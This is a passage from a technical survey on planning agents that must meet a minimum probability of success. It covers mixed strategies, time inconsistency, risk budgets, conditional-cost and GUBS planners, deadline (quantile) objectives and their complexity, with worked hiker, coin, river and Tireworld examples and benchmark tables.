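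With conditional time, one more percentage point of reliability at a floor of 95% would again add about 1.2 steps. But staying at home no longer saves time, because a hiker who takes the ridge in 95% of cases and stays at home in the rest still has a conditional time of 20 steps.

Like a failure penalty, the number of steps a success is worth also limits how long the agent keeps trying. If a success is worth 120 steps, a hiker whose only way round a storm takes 150 improves the score by giving up. Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a chance constraint can be "controversial" for a similar reason. When every safe action does badly on the objective, the optimal policy may be to take an action that is likely to violate safety.

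The controller also has to track whether the system has already left the safe region. Once it has, the controller can no longer earn the reward for safety, so it minimizes only cost. A limit on the probability of any failure gives an agent no reason to keep a failure small or to avoid a second one. If the damage varies, the designer has to include it in the cost or set a separate limit on it.

### Telling two coins apart

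Sequential testing, a theory the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, offers an example we can solve completely by hand. Suppose an agent has a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. The agent must say which kind of coin it has, with at most a 5% chance of error, after as few flips as possible. It can't reach a dead end, because it can always collect more evidence, so failure means giving the wrong answer.

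Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the lead matters, that is, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. If the agent stops as soon as either side has a lead of $k$, the odds that it is right are $1.5^k$ to 1, and its probability of error is

$$e_k=\frac{1}{1+1.5^k}.$$

The expected number of flips follows from the average speed at which the lead grows. With the 60% coin, heads gain $0.6-0.4=0.2$ per flip on average. The final lead is $k$ with probability $1-e_k$ and $-k$ with probability $e_k$, which averages $k(1-2e_k)$. The expected number of flips is therefore

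$$N_k=\frac{k\,(1-2e_k)}{0.2},$$

and by symmetry it is the same for the other coin.

| Lead at which the agent stops | Probability of a correct answer | Expected flips | Extra flips per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.9% | 25.2 | – |
| 7 | 94.5% | 31.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 96.2% | 37.0 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 97.5% | 42.7 | 4.7 |

Stopping at a lead of 7 just misses the required 95% probability of success. Stopping at a lead of 8 exceeds it by 1.2 percentage points and takes about 37 flips on average. The agent can use up this margin by choosing its target at random before the first flip, picking 7 with 70% probability and 8 with 30%. The error rate is then almost exactly 5%, and the average falls to about 33 flips. In this range, each extra percentage point of reliability takes another 3.3 flips.

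Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average than a rule of this kind. The fixed leads are therefore the corners of the frontier, and mixing leads of 7 and 8 is the best plan for a 5% error rate. An agent that chose the number of flips in advance and then went with the majority would need about 65, and most of the reduction from that number comes from stopping early rather than from randomizing.

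The agent always knows how sure it is when it stops. It is 94.5% sure after a lead of 7 and 96.2% sure after a lead of 8. Its confidence averages 95% over all runs, though it is never exactly 95% in any one run.

### After the draw

The hiker's coin toss raises the same difficulty more sharply. Before the toss, the plan has a 95% chance of success. After it, half of the runs are on the ridge with a 100% chance and half are in the canyon with a 90% chance. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* acknowledges that someone who knows how the coin fell may see a violation of the limit.

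Whether this matters depends on whom the floor is meant to protect. An operator who sends out a thousand delivery drones cares mainly about how many arrive, and with a mixture the promised share does. A passenger who learns that the draw picked the risky route can reasonably object that their own chance of arriving is now below the floor. If the floor has to hold for every run even after the draw, the hiker can only take the ridge, and the expected time rises from 14 steps back to 20.

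A second problem arises if the agent itself reconsiders, as when the hiker applies the 95% rule again after the toss. If the toss selects the canyon, the plan is now below the floor and needs changing. If it selects the ridge, the plan is five percentage points above the floor, and the hiker could save time by accepting more risk. In both cases the best plan is to toss again, so if tossing takes no time, the hiker keeps tossing and never sets out.

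Economists and control theorists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if an agent that reconsiders it later, by the same rule, would depart from it. The inconsistency arises here because the success probability changes during a run as events turn out well or badly. A floor set at the start limits only the average of that probability over all the ways the run might go, not its value halfway through.

A hiker who minimizes time plus a fixed penalty for failure has no reason to change the plan after the toss. With a penalty of 120 steps, the ridge scores 20 and the canyon scores $8+0.1\times120=20$, both before the toss and after it. But a fixed penalty cannot produce the right mixture on its own. Because the two routes tie, a hiker who always took the canyon would score equally well but succeed only 90% of the time.

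### Renewed floors and risk budgets

Reapplying a floor does more damage once the agent is on its way. Suppose the trip crosses ten mountains in a row, each with a ridge and a canyon like the first. A hiker who applies the 95% floor afresh at the foot of every mountain tosses the coin ten times. Each decision meets the rule, but the probability of completing the trip is

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60.$$

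The hiker ignores the risk it took on earlier mountains and starts each new one with a full 5% allowance for failure. This shortens a successful trip to about 143 steps on average. Under a single 95% floor for the whole trip, the hiker can take one canyon in every second trip, and a successful trip takes about 194 steps. Any system that plans in stages and checks the required probability only for the stage ahead can make this mistake without ever breaking its rule.

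One remedy is a *risk budget*, the total failure probability allowed over a run, which the designer divides among the parts of the run. With a budget of 5% and ten mountains, each could receive 0.5%. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so the whole trip is at least 95% reliable. But this division can be wasteful. Suppose only the last mountain has a canyon. A limit of 0.5% lets the hiker use the canyon in one trip out of twenty, which saves 0.6 steps on average, while the other nine mountains' shares go unused. If the hiker could use the whole 5% on the last mountain, the average saving would be 6 steps.

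In *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013) object to safety levels fixed in advance for each moment, because such levels cannot respond to what happens on the way. They propose to carry the remaining risk allowance along as part of the state. The allowance $r_t$ obeys these rules:

- It starts at the total that the designer permits, $r_0=1-p$.
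- It stays between 0 and 1, and at every moment its expected next value equals its present value.
- If the run fails, it ends at 1.

A quantity that satisfies the second rule is a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has no tendency to do either. The rules guarantee the floor in one line. Since the final allowance is 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in every other,

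$$P(\text{failure})\le\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{end}}]=r_0=1-p.$$

Planning this way excludes no policy that meets the floor. For any such policy, one can construct a suitable allowance from its probability of failure, given what has happened so far, plus any margin it leaves unused.

The hiker's allowance for failure starts at 5%. On a single mountain, the coin toss raises it to 10% if the result is the canyon and lowers it to 0% if the result is the ridge, so the average stays at 5%. In the canyon, a wrong turn (10% of cases) raises the allowance to 100% and a safe passage lowers it to 0%, so the average stays at 10%. On the ten-mountain trip, a hiker who has come safely through one canyon therefore has no allowance left and must take the ridge on the remaining mountains. If the hiker instead spreads the risk evenly, each mountain can have a failure probability of about 0.51%, and the allowance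 of a trip that is still going falls to 4.5% after the first mountain and 2.5% after the fifth.

The policy now depends on both the state and the allowance. If the allowance is below the lowest failure probability that any policy can attain from the current state, the requirement can't be met. If it is at least as high as the failure probability of the policy that would be fastest without the limit, the agent can follow that policy to the end. The planner has to weigh speed against risk only when the allowance is between these two values.

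Huynh and colleagues motivate their approach with a robot that random disturbances have pushed in among obstacles. They argue that it would be safer for the controller to raise the required probability of safety there and lower it again in open space. But their equations keep the failure probability within an overall budget, which can require the opposite. If the allowed failure probability is already the lowest attainable, it has to rise when the robot drifts into danger, because no policy can meet the old limit any more.

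The method also leaves some runs riskier than others. The hiker in the canyon still has a 10% chance of failure. The allowance adds a record of why that figure is acceptable, so an agent that reconsiders midway has the information it needs to continue with the original plan.

In simulations, Huynh and colleagues sent a robot across a field of obstacles with narrow corridors between them. The policy that ignored the limit on collision probability went through the corridors and collided in 49.27% of 2,000 runs. The most cautious policy went around the obstacles and never collided in another 2,000 runs. With the limit set at 40%, the robot collided in about 40% of 5,000 runs, and with other limits the collision rate also stayed very close to the permitted figure. The planner used almost the whole allowance although a route without collisions was available. Its objective combined energy use with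 a discounted reward for reaching the goal, which favored early arrival but did not minimize time alone.

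## Planning algorithms and what their benchmarks show

Finding the best plan for two routes and a coin takes a few lines of arithmetic. A robot that can move in four directions on a map of 1,000 squares has $4^{1000}$ fixed policies, so a planning program has to find the best one without listing them all. The difficulty depends mainly on which runs count towards the average time. If all runs count, the problem reduces to a linear program, which standard software can solve. If only successful runs count, the planning program also has to keep track of the time already spent.

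An easier task, which planning researchers call AtLeastProb, is to find out whether any policy meets the required probability of success. Roche and colleagues point out that a program for this task stops as soon as it finds a reliable enough policy, however slow that policy is.

### Planning with expected visits

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. To put a planning problem in this form, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program is

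$$\min_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mathbf{1}_{s=\text{start}}+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ where the agent still acts},$$

$$\sum_{s,a}P(\text{goal}\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ge p.$$

The equations require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, with the start counting as one entry. The last line sets the minimum success probability. Its left-hand side is the expected number of arrivals at the goal, which equals the success probability because a run arrives at most once. Given a solution $x$, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. If the objective counts each step as 1, this policy has the lowest expected time over all runs, including failed ones, of any policy that meets the minimum.

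Take again the agent whose attempts last one step and succeed half the time, and which can give up at no cost. Let $x$ be the expected number of attempts and $g$ the expected number of times it gives up. With a floor of 75%, the constraints are

$$x+g=1+\tfrac12x,\qquad \tfrac12x\ge0.75.$$

The smallest solution is $x=1.5$ and $g=0.25$. The agent should therefore try with probability $1.5/1.75=6/7$ each time and give up with probability $1/7$. It then succeeds in exactly 75% of runs and takes 1.5 steps on average, the same as an agent that gives up after two failed attempts.

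The program has one variable for every pair of state and action, which is too many for large problems. *i-dual*, an algorithm by Felipe Trevizan and three co-authors, avoids building the whole program. It begins with a small region around the start and uses optimistic estimates for everything beyond the region's edge. It solves this small program, adds the edge states that the solution reaches, and repeats until the solution reaches no unexplored state. That solution is optimal for the whole problem, because no alternative has a better estimate even when the estimates are optimistic.

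i-dual handles dead ends by adding an artificial action that leads from them to the goal at a high penalty. According to Roche and colleagues, this in effect puts success before everything else.

The chance-constrained planner by Hong and colleagues also uses heuristic search. The designer lists undesirable states and chooses the number of steps $H$ over which the planner must limit the probability of entering them. The planner quickly finds a cautious plan that respects this limit and then keeps improving it, so an operator who interrupts the search still has a safe plan.

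The limit on crashes applies only to the listed states, so an aircraft that circles safely until step $H$ satisfies it without ever arriving. To make the limit also enforce a minimum probability of arrival, the designer would also have to list every state in which the aircraft has not arrived by step $H$.

### Why conditional time needs a clock

In the example of repeated attempts, the agent that gives up at random and the agent that stops after two attempts have the same success probability and the same unconditional time, but successful runs average 1.75 steps for the first and 1.33 for the second. On average, both agents make 1.5 attempts and give up 0.25 times per run, so they are identical in a linear program over these averages.

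No policy that depends only on the current state can average fewer than 1.75 steps over its successful runs in this example. If such a policy succeeds with probability $q$, its successful runs take $1+q$ steps on average, and mixing several such policies cannot lower this average. The agent has to count its attempts to reach 1.33.

The reason is that conditional time is the ratio $V/q$, where $V=\mathbb{E}[T\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}]$.

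Suppose the agent has already spent $t$ steps, and let $R$ be the number of steps still to come. The expected contribution of the run to $V$ is then

$$t\cdot P(\text{success from here})+\mathbb{E}[R\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}].$$

The steps already taken count only if the run succeeds, so the agent needs $t$ to judge how much a success would raise the average. The formula includes nothing else about the past. Roche and colleagues used this to prove that a cost-dependent policy can match any policy that remembers the whole history.

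Keeping track of time can help even if the agent never gives up. In the example behind their proof, a careful action costs 5 and reaches the goal 10% of the time; if it fails, the agent can try again. A leap costs 1 and reaches the goal 60% of the time; if it fails, the agent is stuck in a dead end. One careful attempt followed, if needed, by a leap succeeds with probability 0.64, and its successful runs cost 5.84 on average. An agent that chooses between the two actions with the same probabilities every time can also succeed with probability 0.64, but its successful runs cost about 6.13 on average.

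### Two searches, one inside the other

Roche and colleagues' method for conditional time replaces each state $s$ with pairs $(s,r)$, where $r$ is the time spent so far. It requires whole-number costs and a budget $B$, and counts any run that exceeds the budget as a failure. Since $r$ rises with every action, the agent can never return to the same pair, so the planner can work backwards from the largest $r$ to zero.

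The outer search looks for the lowest conditional time, using a method Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967 for minimizing ratios. The planner starts with a guess $\lambda$ and finds the policy with the lowest $V-\lambda q$ among those that meet the floor. If the guess is too high, this minimum is negative, so the policy's ratio $V/q$ is below $\lambda$. The planner uses that ratio as its next guess and repeats until the minimum is zero.

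The inner search enforces the floor by adjusting a reward of $\mu$ steps for each success, in the same way as the search for the price of the floor. The constant $\Lambda$ in the score of a successful run is therefore $\lambda+\mu$. For each value of $\Lambda$, the planner computes the best policy by backward induction. If every action takes one step, the equation is

$$W(s,r)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s',r+1),\qquad W(\text{goal},r)=r-\Lambda,$$

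with $W=0$ in dead ends and after the budget runs out.

For the repeated attempts, with a floor of 75% and a budget of 10 steps, the search takes three rounds:

1. The planner starts with $\lambda=10$. Any success in fewer than 10 steps has a negative score, which is better than failing, so the best policy makes at least nine attempts. Its conditional time is about 1.98.
2. With $\lambda=1.98$, a success on the second attempt scores slightly above zero. Without a floor, the agent would stop after one attempt and succeed only half the time. The inner search raises $\mu$ until $\Lambda$ passes 2, which makes the second attempt worthwhile. The conditional time falls to 1.33.
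3. With $\lambda=1.33$, the planner finds the same policy again and $V-\lambda q$ is zero, so the search ends.

When no single policy meets the floor exactly, the method returns a mixture.

Tracking time along with the state makes the problem much larger. One test problem grew from 1,302 states to about 103,000 state-time pairs, although the planner still solved every test problem in under 5 seconds. The number of pairs is proportional to the number of time steps in the budget, so measuring time in seconds instead of minutes makes the problem sixty times larger. The result is optimal only among policies that stay within the time budget.

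In their work on conditional rewards, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) proved that for the maximizing version of the problem, deciding whether some policy exceeds a given average is PSPACE-complete, even when no state can recur. This suggests that no method will be fast in every case, because computer scientists do not expect fast general algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems. The difficulty matters less for time than for money, because a single action can cost a million dollars but always counts as one step. If no state recurs, a run cannot have more steps than there are states, so the table of pairs stays manageable.

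Otsubo solved an approximate version of the same problem in 2024 by treating it as a game. The agent picks a policy to minimize a weighted total of time and failure, while an opponent picks the weights to maximize it. These weights serve the same purpose as the multiplier $\mu$. The solution is again a mixture of policies that keep track of the time spent.

### A fixed utility for reaching the goal

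Freire and Delgado's GUBS criterion, which adds a constant $K$ to the utility of every successful run, also leads to cost-dependent policies, but elapsed time has the opposite effect on the agent's caution.

Suppose a hiker reaches the foot of the mountain $t$ steps into a longer trip. The ridge still takes 20 steps and always succeeds, and the canyon takes 8 and succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that minimizes conditional time with $\Lambda=140$ takes the ridge if $t$ is below 12 and the canyon if $t$ is between 12 and 132. After 132 steps it gives up. Under GUBS, with $K=1$ and $u(T)=e^{-0.1T}$, the canyon is better only if

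$$0.9\,\big(e^{-0.1(t+8)}+1\big)>e^{-0.1(t+20)}+1,$$

which holds for $t$ up to 9. From the tenth step on, the hiker takes the ridge.

Under conditional time, delay makes a success less valuable, so a late hiker has less to lose by taking a risk. Under GUBS, delay uses up the part of the utility that depends on speed but leaves $K$ unchanged, so a late hiker has little to gain by hurrying and still has $K$ to lose. GUBS gives more sensible behaviour for a delivery that remains useful when it is late.

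*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) uses this property to solve GUBS problems exactly when the utility is exponential. It proves that once the accumulated cost passes a threshold, $C_{\max}$, the best policy no longer depends on that cost. The policy then maximizes the probability of success and uses speed only to break ties. The planner can therefore compute this final policy, find $C_{\max}$ and work backwards from $C_{\max}$ to a cost of zero.

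Storing a separate rule for every moment up to $C_{\max}$ takes a lot of memory, so Freire and colleagues also tested policies that may change at only a few moments. $C_{\max}$ was 44 and 123 in their two test problems, but policies with just five well-chosen moments came very close to the optimum. The most useful moments were early in the run. For larger problems, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, presents a solver that samples possible futures.

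### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a smaller version of their river problem. The grid is five columns wide, with a bank on each side, a waterfall at row 1 and a bridge at row 100. The agent starts on one bank at row 2 and has to reach row 1 on the other. The bridge route always reaches the goal and takes 201 steps. The agent walks 98 steps up the bank, 4 across the bridge and 99 back down. Swimming is shorter, but on any stroke the current may instead carry the agent one row towards the waterfall.

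The experiments used three rivers, where the probability of drifting on each stroke was 40%, 60% or 80%. With $K=1$, the agent reached the goal more than 96% of the time in all three, although the paper's theorem guarantees only 50%. Unlike under the success-first rule, the agent under GUBS took the bridge only in the roughest river, and only when $K$ was high enough. In the calmer rivers, it could swim and still succeed almost every time.

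On the roughest river, GUBS had a lower success probability than a fixed failure penalty or discounting for the same average cost of successful runs. A utility that falls more slowly with time reduced the difference. This suggests that the difference came from the exponential utility, which gives little weight to delays late in a run.

Freire and colleagues later removed the certain route by adding a 1% chance of falling into the river at each step along the bank. They compared GUBS with a success-first rule on two grids:

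| Height of the grid | Rule | Success probability | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rows | Success first | 92.1% | 47.8 |
| 50 rows | GUBS | 91.7% | 38.7 |
| 100 rows | Success first | 96.1% | 94.0 |
| 100 rows | GUBS | 95.9% | 61.6 |

On the taller grid, the agent reduced its cost by about a third by accepting a probability of success 0.2 percentage points lower.

### Setting the utility so that a floor holds

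A designer with a required probability of success still has to choose $K$. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derived a formula for it. Suppose the utility $u$ of a run's time is never below zero and approaches zero for endless runs. Let $u_{\text{safe}}$ be the average utility of time over the successful runs of the success-first policy, and let $u_{\text{fast}}$ be the highest such average that any policy can attain. A policy that misses the floor $p$ has a total utility below $p\,(u_{\text{fast}}+K)$. The success-first policy has a total of $q_{\max}(u_{\text{safe}}+K)$, where $q_{\max}$ is the highest attainable success probability. No policy that misses the floor can be optimal if the second total is at least as large as the first, which is the case when

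$$K\ \ge\ \frac{p\,u_{\text{fast}}-q_{\max}\,u_{\text{safe}}}{q_{\max}-p}.$$

Finding $u_{\text{fast}}$ exactly would require solving another planning problem. The planner can instead use the utility of the shortest route possible if every action had its most favorable outcome. Ordinary shortest-path search finds this route, and the guarantee still holds because no policy can have a higher average utility.

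The 2025 paper tests the formula on a river 15 rows high with a 40% chance of drifting, where the agent can only swim toward the far bank. This version can be worked out by hand. An agent that enters the water at row $y$ and succeeds always takes $2y+1$ steps: $y-2$ up the bank, 4 across, and $y-1$ down, either on foot or with the current. It succeeds if it completes three strokes across before the current carries it to row 1.

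| Row where the agent crosses | Success probability | Steps in a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.1% | 11 |
| 6 | 90.4% | 13 |
| 7 | 95.02% | 15 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 17 |
| 11 | 99.7% | 23 |
| 15 (bridge) | 100% | 31 |

With a floor of 95%, the fastest acceptable plan is to enter at row 7. The shortest lucky route takes 5 steps and the bridge takes 31, so with $u(T)=e^{-0.1T}$ the formula gives

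$$K=\frac{0.95\,e^{-0.5}-e^{-3.1}}{0.05}\approx10.6.$$

$K=10.6$ is lower than the 19 from Freire and Delgado's general theorem, but still much higher than necessary. With this value, the agent walks up to row 11, so it takes 23 steps and succeeds 99.7% of the time. With any $K$ between about 0.74 and 1.37, it would have entered at row 7.

The tests in the 2025 paper show the same pattern. The policies always met the required probability of success, but they were often slower and more reliable than the fastest policies that met it. The agent never entered the river at row 14, whatever probability was required. When $K$ is high enough for the agent to go that far up the bank, the remaining benefit of speed is too small to justify skipping the last step to the bridge.

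A designer who dislikes policies that use up all of the allowed failure probability may welcome this extra reliability, but does not choose how much there is. The amount depends on how loose the formula is for a given map.

The later paper on formal reachability guarantees by Roche and colleagues presents such a formula as a practical approximation to minimizing conditional cost under a floor on the probability of success. Its benchmarks are Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld, in which a robot stacks blocks that can explode and destroy what lies beneath them. The method had a significantly lower expected cost than i-dual, which favoured the safest policies, and it avoided the failure-seeking bias of the chance-constrained planner.

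### Tests against the safest policy

Roche and colleagues tested their conditional-time planner on seven river problems and nine Triangle Tireworld problems. In Triangle Tireworld, a car travels on a grid of roads and may get a flat tyre after any move. Spare tyres are available along the border, but the direct routes through the interior have few or none.

For each problem they set 20 evenly spaced floors and measured how far the conditional cost fell below that of the success-first policy. They ran the same test on a linear program that minimizes unconditional cost plus a failure penalty. At each floor it could use the best of four penalties, from 1 to 1,000. These are eight of the 16 problems:

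| Problem | Cost of the safest policy | Linear program: average saving (peak) | Conditional-time planner: average saving (peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 22 rows | 62.8 | 1% (10%) | 17% (54%) |
| Tireworld, 40 rows | 120.4 | 1% (4%) | 10% (29%) |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, 20% risk of a flat | 63.2 | 4% (22%) | 23% (60%) |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, 50% risk of a flat | 91.0 | 0% (4%) | 10% (28%) |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, extra spares | 47.1 | 7% (15%) | 17% (40%) |
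| River, 30 × 35 | 96.0 | 33% (33%) | 45% (60%) |
| River, 35 × 35, 20% drift | 101.0 | 39% (40%) | 50% (61%) |
| River, 35 × 35, 40% drift | 101.0 | 0% (0%) | 23% (45%) |

Across all 16 problems, the conditional-time planner saved an average of 10% to 23% in Tireworld and 23% to 50% in the rivers. The linear program averaged at most 7% in Tireworld but 30% to 40% in most of the rivers.

The peak savings occur at success-probability floors that few operators would set. Lowering the floor only adds policies to choose from, so the largest saving always occurs at the lowest floor. In the Tireworld problem with extra spares, the conditional cost fell from 47.1 to 28.4 at a floor of 2%, which matches the 40% peak in the table, but 98 cars out of 100 fail to arrive at that floor. The averages also include many low floors, so an operator who needs 95% reliability should expect a below-average saving.

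Tireworld leaves little room for savings at high floors. In most of the problems, each move away from the spare tyres has a 30% chance of ending the run. At a floor of 95%, a car can risk one such move in only one run out of six. Even at a floor of 2%, a route can include only about 11 of them, since $0.7^{11}\approx0.02$. The limit on risky moves stays the same as the grid grows while the safe route gets longer, which is probably why the savings shrink.

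At the 2% floor, the linear program also succeeded 2% of the time, but its successful runs had an average cost of 39.8, compared with 28.4 for the conditional-time planner. Roche and colleagues found that the linear program kept roughly the same route at every floor and mainly changed how many runs failed, while their planner switched to shorter, riskier routes.

They acknowledge that the comparison may seem unfair, because neither of the other planners minimizes conditional cost. They reply that no existing planner did, although Otsubo had already solved the approximate version. The ranking was predictable, since an exact method for minimizing a quantity should do at least as well on that quantity as any other method under the same limits. For the same reason, the linear program would do best on unconditional cost plus the penalty. The experiment shows how large the difference is, but not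 how much of it comes from faster routes and how much from abandoning slow runs, which also lowers conditional cost.

When the required probability of success was a more realistic 95%, Otsubo's simulated robot switched to a faster route. It passed to the left of an obstacle more often than the safest policy, which usually made a wide detour to the right.

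## Deadlines: the fewest steps within which success is likely enough

A traveller who knows only the average length of a trip still doesn't know when to leave for the airport. What the traveller needs is a time by which arrival is likely enough. With a success floor $p$, the objective becomes the smallest number of steps $N$ within which some policy reaches the goal with probability at least $p$:

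$$N^*(p)=\min\Big\{N:\ \max_{\pi}P^{\pi}(T\le N)\ \ge\ p\Big\}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps until the agent reaches the goal, or infinity if it never does. Runs that hit a dead end or arrive late both count as failures, so the designer no longer has to choose between unconditional and conditional time.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) calls this problem a quantile query. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies the yes-or-no version, which is whether any policy reaches the goal by a fixed deadline with at least a fixed probability.

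### One curve for two problems

The reverse problem fixes the deadline and maximizes the chance of meeting it. Transport researchers call it the stochastic on-time arrival problem. Let $G(N)$ be the best chance that any policy has of arriving within $N$ steps. $G(N)$ never decreases as $N$ grows, so $N^*(p)$ is the first $N$ at which $G(N)$ reaches $p$. Solving the reverse problem for every deadline therefore also solves the original problem for every required probability.

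For the ridge and the canyon, $G(N)$ is zero below 8 steps, 90% from 8 to 19 steps and 100% from 20 steps on. The earliest deadline is therefore 8 steps for any floor up to 90%, and 20 for any higher floor. Choosing between the routes by coin toss doesn't help, because the hiker's chance of arriving by any given step is then the average of the two routes' chances, which is never more than the higher of the two. By step 8, for example, that chance is only 45%.

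At a floor of 95%, the ridge has five percentage points of slack, which an agent that minimizes expected time would give up for speed. Under the deadline objective, giving them up doesn't help, because no use of the canyon brings the deadline down to 19. But the objective doesn't require the agent to keep the slack, since a hiker who tosses the coin also meets the floor by step 20. A planner keeps the five points only if it then picks the policy with the best chance of arriving within $N^*$ steps. Even then, little slack remains when $G(N)$ rises in small increments. For example, an agent whose one-step attempts succeed half the time needs five attempts to meet a floor of 95%, and it succeeds in 96.9% of runs.

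The policy that is fastest on average can be a poor choice when there is a deadline. Randour and colleagues describe a commuter who can drive, cycle or take the train. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which has a 10% chance of occurring. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train takes 37 minutes if it is on time, which happens 90% of the time. If it is late, the commuter waits 3 minutes at a time, and each wait has a 90% chance of ending with a train. A commuter who has to arrive within 40 minutes with 95% probability should take the train, which arrives in time with 99% probability, although it is about 4 minutes slower than the car on average.

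Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, measured how far a budget equal to the average goes. They computed the best chance of staying within a cost limit, for limits set at various multiples of the lowest expected cost. The problems were random ones with 10,000 states and eight types from a 2011 planning competition, three of which appear here:

| Limit, as a multiple of the lowest expected cost | Random problems | Traffic | Elevators | Navigation |
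|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 59% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 82% | 89% | 100% |

In the eight competition problems, setting the limit to the lowest expected number of steps gave success probabilities between 0% and 77%. A designer who requires at least a 95% chance of success would need a limit well above that average in most of them, and couldn't work out how far above from the average alone.

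### Counting down

To find $G(N)$, the planner adds the remaining time to the state. Let $P(s,r)$ be the best chance of reaching the goal from state $s$ within $r$ more steps. Then

$$P(s,r)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,P(s',r-1),$$

with $P(\text{goal},r)=1$, and $P(s,0)=0$ everywhere else. The planner fills in the layer for $r=1$ from the layer for $r=0$, then the layer for $r=2$, and so on. It can stop at the first layer in which the starting state's value reaches the floor, and the number of that layer is $N^*$.

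With a deadline, one sweep yields the best policy for every starting state and every shorter deadline. Planning for conditional time also needs a clock, but it requires a search for two further constants, $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Hou and colleagues also prove that the agent never needs to randomize. On their random problems, one sweep covered every limit up to the lowest expected cost in about 10 seconds, while an ordinary repeated update took nearly 8 minutes for a single limit. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error, by adding to the state the amount of reward the agent still has to collect.

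An example from Haase and Kiefer, with costs treated as hours, shows why the remaining time matters. The first leg of a trip takes 1 or 3 hours with equal probability. For the second leg, the traveller can choose a road that always takes 3 hours, or a shortcut that takes 1 or 6 hours with equal probability. The shortcut is slower on average, at 3.5 hours.

| Hours left at the start of the second leg | Chance of arriving in time by road | By shortcut |
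|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 to 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the deadline is 5 hours. If the first leg is fast, the traveller has 4 hours left and should take the road. If it is slow, 2 hours remain and only the shortcut can get them there in time. This policy succeeds with probability $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=75\%$, whereas a traveller who chooses the road or the shortcut in advance succeeds only half the time.

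The same policy also succeeds 75% of the time with a deadline of 4 hours, so 4 hours is the earliest deadline when the required probability of success is 75%. Any higher required probability needs a deadline of 6 hours.

The traveller has to fix this deadline once, before setting out. Suppose that after a slow first leg, with 1 hour left, the traveller recalculates the earliest time by which arrival is at least 75% likely. The shortcut now offers only a 50% chance, so the traveller takes the road and arrives at hour 6. Each new plan meets the 75% requirement, but for a later deadline, so a traveller who always replans this way meets the original 4-hour deadline only half the time.

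A satellite navigation system can follow such a policy because it can change its advice at every junction, but a printed route is fixed. *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem* (Niknami and Samaranayake, 2014) gives a method for finding the best fixed route, which is harder to find because a section of the best route may not be the best way between that section's endpoints. The method first computes the table for the adaptive policy, then scores each partial route by the driver's chance of arriving on time if they follow it and can adapt afterwards. No fixed continuation can give a higher chance than that score, so if the search always extends the partial route with the highest score, the first complete route it returns is the best one. The search took about half a minute on road networks with tens of thousands of segments, or under half a second with preprocessing.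 The method assumes that delays on different roads are independent, which is not true during a rush hour or a snowstorm.

### How hard the problem is

As with conditional time, the table grows in proportion to the time limit. A map of 1,000 squares and a deadline of 200 steps give only 200,000 entries, but a deadline of a million steps, which can be written in 20 binary digits, requires a million layers. Computer scientists call this kind of algorithm *pseudo-polynomial* because its running time grows with the value of the deadline rather than with its number of digits. Most of the theory is about whether a better algorithm could avoid building all the layers.

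For costs, the answer is probably no. Haase and Kiefer proved that deciding whether any policy stays within a budget with a given probability is PSPACE-hard, even if no state can recur. The difficulty comes from large costs that can add up in very many ways, as in the example, where the best second leg depends on the exact amount already spent. When states can recur and the requirement may combine several limits on the total cost, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. They left open whether a single upper limit is equally hard in that case. They also showed that finding the smallest sufficient budget is essentially no harder than checking one budget. If every policy eventually reaches the goal, a formula gives a budget that is always large enough, and a binary search up to that budget finds the smallest one that suffices. With 10 states, unit costs, no transition probability below 0.1 and a required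 success probability of 95%, the formula gives about 300 billion steps, but the search needs fewer than 40 checks.

Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, settled a closely related question in which only the number of steps matters. They showed that when the deadline is written in binary, deciding whether a particular first action gives the best chance of reaching the target in time is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. They left open whether it is equally hard to decide if some policy attains a given expected reward within the deadline.

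The problem is hard only when the deadline is enormous compared with the number of states, so this difficulty matters little for a robot on a map. If the required probability of success is exactly 100%, the problem is easy whatever the deadline, because the planner can ignore the probabilities and consider only the worst possible outcome of each action.

### Gambling when time is short

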